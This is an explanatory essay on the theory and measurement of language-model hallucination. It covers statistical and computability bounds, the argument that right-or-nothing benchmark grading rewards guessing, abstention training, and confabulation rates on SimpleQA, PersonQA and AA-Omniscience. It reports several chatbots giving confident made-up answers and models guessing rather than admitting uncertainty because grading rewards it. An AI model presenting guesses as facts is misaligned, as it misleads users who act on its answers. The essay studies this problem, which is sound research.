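The proof considers the two ways the classifier can go wrong. It may accept a false statement, which means the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement's probability in the test is 1/(2|E|), so the mistake is at least twice as likely in the model's output as in the test. The classifier may also reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability must still fall on statements below the 1/|E| threshold. The true statements among these can account for at most |V|/|E| of it in total, so the rest falls on false ones.

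δ is also likely to be small in a base model. If the probabilities above the threshold were too high or too low overall, multiplying them all by one constant would improve the model's predictions, and training should find such a simple improvement.

For questions and answers, Kalai and colleagues count valid and wrong responses per question. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. Take an err_iiv of 0.10 and a δ of 0.02, both invented for illustration:

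err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.02 ≈ 0.17

At least about 17% of the birthdays the model writes will be wrong. A test error rate of 0.10 could come from a model that has memorised the birthdays for 80% of the questions and has no information about the other 20%. For those, it spreads its probability evenly, giving each date 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and fails half of the test statements about those people, or 10% of the whole test. When the same model writes birthdays, it gets almost all of that 20% wrong, which is close to the 17% bound.

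In a special case, with N training examples and again with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least the singleton rate minus 2/364, minus δ, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. The last term lowers the bound by 12 percentage points for a million examples but only half a point for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is about the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher bound from the same premises.

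### Escaping by saying "I don't know"

Suppose developers now teach the model in this example to answer "I don't know" for the 20% of people it has no data on. The model then makes no errors, but the inequality still holds because δ, which measures miscalibration, rises to 0.20. If the training text always gave a date for these people, a model that declines to give one no longer matches the text, and that mismatch counts as miscalibration. Developers are still free to train the model to abstain.

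Kalai and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Anyone could build a system that never hallucinates, they write, from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, provided it said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit the picture too. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made the match between its confidence and its accuracy worse. The three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai came from DeepSeek-V3 in its finished, post-trained form, so the bound does not explain them by itself. (Kalai and colleagues blame the guessing that survives post-training on how developers grade their models, which is a separate argument.)

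Two theorems from 2026 limit how far a model can avoid errors merely by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that a model cannot do so if it keeps producing statements that were not in its training text, which they call innovation. If true statements are rare and nothing distinguishes the unseen true ones from the unseen false ones, almost all the probability the model puts on unseen statements will fall on false ones. More training text does not solve this problem for a model that keeps innovating, whereas Kalai and Vempala's bound, under the same assumptions, shrank as the text grew.

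The strength of this argument depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can correctly write a sum that nobody has written before. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that abstains, because "I don't know" is not a new statement.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) challenges the idea that a model could avoid confabulation by abstaining. It assumes perfect data, ideal training and a model that is allowed to decline. It also simplifies the task, so that the model only has to distinguish learned facts from everything else, but it limits the model's memory. The problem then resembles one that programmers have studied since 1970, when Burton Bloom described a compact way to store a set of items. A Bloom filter never misses an item that is in the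 set, but to save space it sometimes accepts one that is not.

Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among plausible claims, a filter that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of the falsehoods needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Accepting one falsehood in a hundred requires 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting one in a million requires 20. No finite amount of memory achieves a rate of exactly zero. They also show that, under the usual training objective, the best use of scarce memory is to give high confidence to all the facts and some of the falsehoods. Forgetting some facts, or being mildly unsure of everything, would score worse. They found the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones tuned on ISBNs.

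Even a low rate of false matches can produce wrong birthdays, because each birthday question has 364 wrong answers. At a rate of one in a hundred, three or four wrong dates would pass as correct for the average stranger. Twenty bits per fact seems small, and each further tenfold cut in false matches takes only 3.3 more, but training doesn't reserve the model's memory for birthdays. Grammar and reasoning use the same weights and do more to improve its predictions. Developers can raise the confidence a model needs before it answers, but for a given amount of memory, this reduces confabulation only by making the model also refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

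This seems to be the best available reason to doubt that "just say you don't know" is an easy fix. It is still a trade-off, and Guo and Li note that the limit no longer matters once a system can look facts up in an outside source.

### A truth designed to defeat every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination without using probabilities. It treats a language model as any computer program that takes a string and always returns one, and the truth as a function, f, that gives a single correct output for every input. Under this definition, a model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, its output differs from f's for at least one input.

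Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Write down a list of models, counting each stage of each model's training as a separate entry. The list may be infinite, so long as a computer could generate it, and it can include every program that runs within the time limits of today's models. Then list all possible questions and fill in a table of answers:

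| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **red** | blue | red | … |
| Model 1 | green | **green** | blue | … |
| Model 2 | red | blue | **blue** | … |
| The truth, f | not red | not green | not blue | … |

Let f's answer to each question differ from the answer on the diagonal, which comes from the model with the same number. Model 0 is then wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on, so every model in the list makes at least one error, whatever its design or training. A small change to f gives each model infinitely many errors. If f's answer to each question differs from the answers of all models up to and including the one with its number (for question 5, models 0 to 5), then each model is wrong about the question that shares its number and every question after it.

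With this f, every model on the list gets only finitely many questions right out of infinitely many. The proof builds f from the models' own answers solely to contradict them, so there is no reason to think that the truth about birthdays or case law behaves like this. The theorem establishes that, for any given list of models, there is some possible set of correct answers on which they all make errors. Xu and colleagues extend the result to real models by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one, which is a much weaker step than the proof.

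They do name some real tasks that are out of reach. Writing out every string of 50 letters from a two-letter alphabet would take more than a quadrillion lines. A chatbot that gave up halfway would have failed, but it would not have confabulated. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, press the point with Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Any model that tries must therefore be wrong infinitely often, and they observe that programmers do ask chatbots whether a loop will terminate. (Their separate proof of infinitely many errors, on the diagonal pattern, contains a slip. The index that should revisit each model again and again, k mod (k + 1), always equals k. Xu and colleagues' version works.)

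In this theorem, however, the model may answer only yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues correctly note that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness", but incompleteness is different from confabulation. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid response to questions that are too hard to compute. Xu and colleagues also allow it, writing that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch. They also concede that their theorem about individual models does not apply to a model that draws on external knowledge.

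The main published reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025), accepts the theorem, strengthens it slightly, and then considers how often the errors would occur. If you toss a coin until it lands tails, infinitely many outcomes begin with at least twenty heads, but their combined probability is about one in a million. Similarly, a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that hardly anyone asks. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any set of correct answers and any distribution of questions, some training procedure brings the probability of error as close to zero as one likes, given enough correct examples.

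The procedure in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty string to everything else. The number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and they show that without further assumptions about language no procedure could do much better in the worst case. The "negligible" result is therefore about as far from engineering practice as the "inevitable" one. But it does establish that the diagonal argument cannot explain why a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, so the explanation has to come from the data or the algorithm.

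In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu and colleagues conclude, as a direct corollary of their theorem, that nobody can use language models automatically in safety-critical decisions without external aids. That may be sensible advice, but the theorem cannot justify it, because the theorem is compatible with a model that makes one error in a billion answers.

### Keeping to the truth and covering all of it

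A third group of theorems shows that the range of output people want from a language model is hard to combine with a guarantee of truth. Without that range, the guarantee is easy to meet. As Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) remark in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, a program that only ever outputs "I am a language model" makes no false statements.

The puzzle goes back to *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), which describes a game in which an adversary secretly picks a "language" from a known, possibly infinite list. A language here is any set of strings, such as the set of all true statements. The adversary reveals members of the set one at a time, and after each one the learner must output a new string that belongs to the set, without ever being told whether it was right. Work from the 1960s and 1980 had shown that in most such games the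 learner can never settle on which language the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can nevertheless reach a point after which every string it outputs is new and valid, which, taken alone, is an optimistic result.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows the trade-off. Suppose the secret set is either all the whole numbers, including negative ones, or all the whole numbers from some starting point upwards. The learner has seen everything from −5 to 100. It can safely keep counting up from 101, because those numbers are in the set either way. But if it only does that and the set is all the whole numbers, it will never get to −6. If it tries −6 and the set starts at −5, it has made something up. Each time the adversary reveals a lower number, the learner faces the same choice about the next number down.

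Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this is generally true. For most collections of candidate languages, no learner in a large class that includes next-token predictors can eventually cover the whole target language without also producing strings outside it. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), found the same tension under every formal definition of breadth proposed in earlier work.

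Full breadth is a demanding requirement, however. A model must be able to produce every valid string it has not yet seen, and no user needs a chatbot that can state every truth. The definition of error is also strict, since a model fails if it gives any probability to a single invalid string. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that if full breadth is not required, a learner can become error-free and still cover a positive fraction of the language, much as the learner in the example can cover the numbers above −5. Researchers are still working out how large that fraction can be, which is the central question of *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026).

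One can also relax the demand for truth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the learner to keep making errors forever, limiting only their long-run share. Collections of languages then form a strict hierarchy, in which some require a higher error rate than others and for some no rate below 100% is achievable. Those last collections contain too many languages to fit even in an infinite list. Every collection of the kind that Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied is at the bottom of the hierarchy, where the learner need only make a finite number of errors.

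The impossibility arises when a learner sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner also given strings labelled as invalid can achieve both truth and full breadth for any collection that can be listed, which may be the most useful finding for chatbots. In the number game, a single label marking −6 as invalid would settle the question. Pre-training supplies few such labels, but post-training can supply many, and Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that such feedback may be crucial for reducing hallucinations without making a model repetitive.

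### Marcus's argument from architecture

Marcus bases his case on how neural networks work rather than on these theorems. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he says that a neural network approximates a function, and that a large language model approximates the way people use language. He grants that the models do this extremely well, but argues that closely approximating how people write about boats is not the same as representing what a boat is. In his view, a model without such representations has no explicit record of facts to check its sentences against, so telling it not to hallucinate is useless because "you can't do basic fact-checking".

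Marcus supports the argument with an experiment he reported in 1998. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks could then copy some even numbers that were not in the training data, but they failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the training had never required a 1 in the last place. A child who understood the rule "copy what you see" would have copied odd numbers just as well. Marcus concluded that such networks interpolate well between their training examples but extrapolate badly beyond them, and he thinks the same is true of today's much larger models.

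Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with an older approach based on explicit rules and stored facts. He compares the neural networks to the fast, reflexive thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and the rsule-based part to Kahneman's slow, deliberate thinking. His example of success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, which he classes as neurosymbolic. He does not promise that the combination would be sufficient. In his list for 2025, he predicted with medium confidence that neurosymbolic AI would become much more prominent.

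Kalai and colleagues' bound counts against this argument because it does not depend on next-word prediction or on the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A neurosymbolic system fitted to the same text would have to guess the same missing birthdays, because changing how a system stores facts does not add facts that the text lacks.

Some evidence also counts against the claim that models have no internal way to check their answers. The default-refusal circuit that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude is a crude check on what the model knows, though it sometimes misfires. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers could often detect a hallucination from the model's internal activity or by asking it further questions.

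Marcus is right that architecture matters for other errors, and Kalai and colleagues show this mathematically using trigram models. These were the standard language models of the 1980s and 1990s, and they predict each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time about whether "her mind" or "his mind" follows. No amount of data would fix this. A network that uses more of the sentence did fix it, and that network is a better statistical model, not a symbolic one.

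"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a similar example, counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Marcus could fairly say that this is the sort of step-by-step procedure he has been asking for, but R1 learned it through further training of a neural network, without a separate symbolic module.

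The two sides disagree less about how to remedy missing facts than their language suggests. Kalai and colleagues offer a database with a calculator attached as proof that hallucination is avoidable, and such a system is old-fashioned symbolic AI. Kalai and Vempala see a justification for having a model consult a fact database as it writes, even one built only from its own training text. Guo and Li's memory limit also loosens when a system can look things up. They all describe an explicit record of facts as a way around the limits they have proved, but none of them says that a language model needs one to write well. A chatbot with web search already has something similar, although it still has to find the right page and use it correctly.

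### What this adds to a forecast for one year

The computability and breadth theorems provide almost no evidence about whether errors would "haunt" generative AI in 2025, because they would hold even if no user ever noticed a mistake. The diagonal argument is also too broad to support Marcus's position, since it covers any computer program that learns the truth only from examples, including neurosymbolic programs that learn this way. If it were the reason chatbots make things up, his neurosymbolic remedy would fail too, which would contradict his statement that AI will presumably solve the problem someday.

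The statistical argument is more useful for forecasting. At the start of 2025, a forecaster could be confident that the next base models would still learn from text full of facts that appear only once, and so would still produce false statements when imitating that text. This applies to birthdays, phone numbers and minor details of obscure people's lives. The argument does not support the companion forecast about "reasoning flubs", because Kalai and Vempala's result does not cover anything that follows a rule.

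The theorems leave developers a choice about how to use post-training and search, which come between the base model and the user. A company could have released a chatbot in 2025 that declined every question about a little-known person unless it had found a source. It would have confabulated far less but refused many more questions. When Marcus predicted that confabulations would continue, he was in effect betting that no major developer would accept that many refusals, or find a way to avoid them while still reducing confabulation, within twelve months.

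## The argument that grading rewards guessing

Developers can train a chatbot to answer "I don't know", yet finished products still guess. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know".

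Kalai and colleagues blame guessing by finished products on the way developers grade their models, since the bound for base models does not explain it. They first made this argument in a 2025 preprint and revised it for *Nature* in April 2026. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A student who is unsure of a date writes "September 30", because "sometime in autumn" would earn nothing.

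The argument is that post-training leaves language models guessing because of how they are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", and developers tune their models to score well on such tests. A model often has some usable signal that it is unsure, but acting on that signal by answering "I don't know" would lower its expected score.

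### Any guess beats a blank

Right-or-nothing grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for giving that answer is p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. A model that picks a random date for each of 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and lose no points for the 997 or so it gets wrong.

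Kalai and colleagues point out that grading still rewards guessing when a model can search the web, because a guess is worth more than a blank whenever the search fails to find a confident answer.

The traditional remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam does this, and the American SAT used to. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets the penalty at t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for an answer is then:

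p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is zero when the model's confidence p equals the threshold t, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint misprints it as 2.) At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain and score 0. At 80% confidence, it is 0.2 points, so the model should answer.

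| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving t points for "I don't know". If t is 0.75, a model that is 60% confident would again do better not to answer.

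### What the leading benchmarks give credit for

In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. Several are multiple-choice tests that do not offer "I don't know" as an option. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems, checks whether the model's fix works, so a broken fix and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, also ranks models by accuracy.

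The exception was WildBench, the one test with partial credit, in which a language model grades another's replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The grader is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer from these instructions, not from actual grades, that "I don't know" could score below a made-up answer, so even this test may favour guessing.

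Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and some tests outside it do reward models for not guessing. In a question from one of them, a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene where a bomb was planted, and the model has to answer who probably planted it. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. But the ten are influential. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's announcements have reported results on several of them.

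It is harder to show that these scores shape the models. Kalai and colleagues write that developers use them throughout development to choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they do not trace any released model's guessing to such a choice. Reinforcement learning is a more direct route because its reward often follows the same rule, giving credit only for correct answers. A model trained this way would learn to guess even without published leaderboards. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for answers, argues that this standard reward does not teach abstention at all.

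Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would help. They argue that a developer can use a single test to stop a chatbot from opening its replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word hardly affects its other scores. But a model that learns to abstain loses points on nearly every other test.

### Signs that a model is unsure

The argument also depends on models having some usable signal of their own uncertainty. Without one, a penalty for wrong answers could make a model abstain more often, but not make it any better at choosing when to abstain.

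Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, looks for such a signal in repeated answers. The software asks the model the same question ten times, changing only the random draw of tokens. A language model then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Finally, the software measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

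semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of the meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers in that group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six name one protein and four name another, it is 0.67. If all ten differ, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would score 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

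Farquhar and colleagues tried this on six open models and five sets of questions, which included trivia, life sciences and mathematical word problems. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the method rated the wrong one as more uncertain 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Measuring the spread of exact wordings, without grouping them by meaning, gave 69%. The models had answered anyway, and according to Farquhar and colleagues, they have information about what they don't know but don't recognize that they have it.

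However, the method misses errors that never vary, and it can raise false alarms. When some answers gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998, it treated them as different and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. The models tested are also old now, and asking every question ten times takes a lot of computation.

Anthropic's tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default, and that a familiar name switches off. This shows that post-training can give a model an effective way to hold back from guessing. The circuit can stop an answer before the model has written any of it, so a model can show uncertainty without making ten attempts.

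A familiar name can mistakenly turn off the mechanism that makes a model decline to answer. The model is then not guessing despite its doubts, because its signal of whether it knows the answer is wrong. Better grading might train a more accurate signal, but a willingness to abstain would not be enough to prevent this kind of confabulation.

Kalai and colleagues argue, in OpenAI's summary of their work, that it can be easier for a model to recognise its limits than to overcome them. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, but one with some ability has the harder task of estimating whether that is enough to answer.

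### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal result as many right answers with as few wrong ones as possible, and the benchmark counts questions that a model does not attempt separately. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's small reasoning models on it:

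| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. If each error loses a full point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51, so both would have scored higher by declining every question.

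The comparison shows how accuracy can hide a large difference in confabulation. It is weaker evidence that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI had found that its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined more questions than its ordinary models did, so reasoning alone does not explain why o4-mini hardly ever abstained. The cause was probably how OpenAI chose to train it. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so it was able to resist whatever pressure leaderboards created.

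For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran a more informative test, giving the same model different instructions. Without added instructions, GPT-5-mini (the paper's name for the newer model) got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When told that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess if unsure, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its accuracy was then slightly higher than that of o4-mini, which was already guessing and changed little when given the same instruction.

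These figures also give a rough idea of how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. When it could choose whether to answer, 43% of its answers were right. If those answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of its extra guesses were right. So it was mostly declining the right questions, which supports the claim that models have a usable signal of their own uncertainty, although more than half of the answers it chose to give were wrong.

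### Telling a model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues would rather change the main benchmarks than add new ones. They propose an "open rubric", in which each question comes with its scoring rule. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, with the model told to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. If the rule is not stated, a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses may each be best for some purpose. If it is stated, a single model can serve all these purposes by adjusting how often it abstains to suit the penalty.

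To see how scoring affects the case for reducing confabulation, they tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives the results for plain questions with no stated penalty. (The shares of wrong answers follow from the paper's rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.)

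| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut errors by at least a third in every model, and by about two-thirds in three of the four. Every model also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. If each wrong answer loses one point, all four models score higher with the safeguard.

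With the scoring rule stated in the question, the safeguard raised the score at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because it came from a different procedure. Abstaining makes no sense when wrong answers carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

Stating a one-point penalty, without the safeguard, raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they remained badly overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. A fair scoring rule at test time therefore cannot fix the problem without further training.

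Abstaining also loses some right answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 10 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 19 wrong ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Someone looking for pub quiz ideas might reasonably prefer that the model guess, while a nurse checking a dose should prefer that it abstain. GPT-5 lost 7 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, so the tradeoff depends on how well a model's uncertainty predicts its errors.

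Another objection is that users may like confident answers. Companies compete for customers as well as for leaderboard places, and post-training often relies on people's ratings. If people rate a fluent guess above "I don't know", those ratings will encourage guessing even if every benchmark changes its scoring. *Machine Bullshit* found that training on people's ratings increased unverified claims, which suggests that this pressure is real. The objection does not refute the mathematics of grading, but it does make changing benchmark scores a less complete remedy.

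Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric may still guess in ordinary conversation. They also concede that sorting every reply into right, wrong or abstained is crude. A person who cannot remember a friend's exact birthday might usefully say "some time in autumn, I think". A model could hedge in the same way, though it would sound unnatural if it said it was "1/365 certain" of a date.

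### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into training. The simplest scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" across several models and sets of questions. It found that the reward directly controlled how much accuracy a model gave up in return for fewer hallucinations, but did not remove the trade-off.

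Fixed rewards can also backfire. The usual training algorithm has the model answer each question several times and strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. Early in training, the attempts at a hard question may all be either wrong answers or abstentions, so the algorithm strengthens the abstentions. Once the model abstains every time, all the attempts score the same and the algorithm has no differences to learn from. The model stops confabulating about those questions but never learns to answer them. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and reports that it can prevent gains in accuracy or even reduce it.

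*To Answer or to Abstain* tries to avoid this by adjusting the reward to each question. It first estimates p, the probability that a version of the model that never abstains will answer correctly, then sets the basic reward for refusing at 1 − p. If that version is right 20% of the time, refusing earns 0.8 points and answering earns 0.2 on average. If it is right 90% of the time, refusing earns only 0.1. A further penalty applies if the model refuses too many questions in the same batch.

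This scheme needs an answer key to estimate p, so it works only during training. On a new question, the model has to estimate its own chances of being right, and those estimates may be less reliable on new subjects. Farquhar and colleagues trained a detector to predict, from a model's internal state, whether its answer was right. The detector did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than the training questions. Semantic entropy needs no such training and beat the detector whether or not the collections matched. A model trained to abstain might generalise better than this separate detector, but the result is a good reason to test such models on unfamiliar material.

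In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a broad test of this kind with AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 datasets for measuring whether models abstain when they should. Their method adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, based on the model's several attempts at each question. It achieved the best abstention scores in five of the benchmark's six categories and kept the model's original accuracy, so better abstention does not always reduce accuracy. But it beat a fixed abstention reward on only 17 of the 31 datasets.

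### Whether the scoring has changed

By spring 2026 scoring had changed slightly. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a newer knowledge benchmark, also penalises wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues consider the net score better than accuracy but still too blunt, because it sets the same 50% confidence threshold for answering every question, whether it is about an acronym or the safe load of a lift.

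Their survey of ten benchmarks reached the same conclusion in the *Nature* version as in the preprint, but it still relied on leaderboards from mid-2025. They note that headlines often report SimpleQA as a plain accuracy score, although its designers wanted to reward models for avoiding wrong answers. Their example is Google's announcement of Gemini 3. In their own test, that model family answered the most questions correctly but usually guessed when it lacked the answer.

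## How often models confabulate, and what the rates measure

Two "hallucination rates" may not be comparable even if they come from the same questions. Every rate divides the number of wrong answers by something. Some testers divide by all the questions, some by the questions the model answered, and some only by the questions it failed to answer correctly. Three invented models taking the same 100-question test show how much this matters:

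| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 57 | 20 |
| Wrong | 43 | 43 | 24 |
| Declined | 7 | 0 | 56 |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 43% | 43% | 24% |
| Wrong ÷ answers given | 46% | 43% | 55% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 86% | 100% | 30% |

The bottom row shows how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it doesn't give the right one. A's rate is nearly three times C's because C usually declines. But C also answers far fewer questions correctly, and a person who acts on one of its answers is more likely to be misled, since 55% of the answers C gives are wrong, compared with 46% of A's.

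Model B is model A after learning the seven answers that A declined to give. It makes the same 43 mistakes, but its rate in the bottom row rises from 86% to 100% because it no longer declines anything. On this measure, a model can appear to get worse just by learning more facts.

### Questions about people

PersonQA is an OpenAI test in which models answer factual questions about public figures without looking anything up. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on the models' tests and risks, gave hallucination rates on PersonQA of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o3's predecessor, o1. The rate for o3, the model to which Marcus had attached his "possible asterisk", was about twice as high as o1's.

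o3 also answered more questions correctly (59%) than o1 (47%) or o4-mini (36%). OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct claims and more incorrect ones. If the published rates are shares of all questions, o1 declined to answer about 37% of the questions and o3 about 8%. On that reading, about 25% of o1's answers and 36% of o3's were wrong.

o3 did worse than o1 on PersonQA whichever denominator is used, but the size of the gap varies. Its error rate is 1.4 times o1's as a share of answers given, and 2.7 times as a share of questions not answered correctly. PersonQA covers a narrow subject, and OpenAI ran it on its own models, so these results alone cannot show that reasoning models in general confabulate more.

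### AA-Omniscience, from November 2025

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, runs a much broader closed-book benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, one draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the program narrowed it to a case the Privy Council decided in 2020 so that only one answer would be right.

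The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert in the field would know the answers, and the team checked their difficulty by testing them on models from many laboratories. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot is wrong about everyday matters.

The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. A second model then marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right and 28.0 is wrong. The benchmark reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and two other measures:

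hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The bottom row of the earlier table shows the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would score zero on the index, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models at launch. Artificial Analysis (2025) announced that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

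GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate at launch, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. GPT-5 resembles model A, and Haiku resembles model C. The published figures imply that GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions and Haiku about 22. Excluding partly right answers, however, 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong, so an answer from either model was about equally likely to mislead someone, despite the 55-point gap between their hallucination rates.

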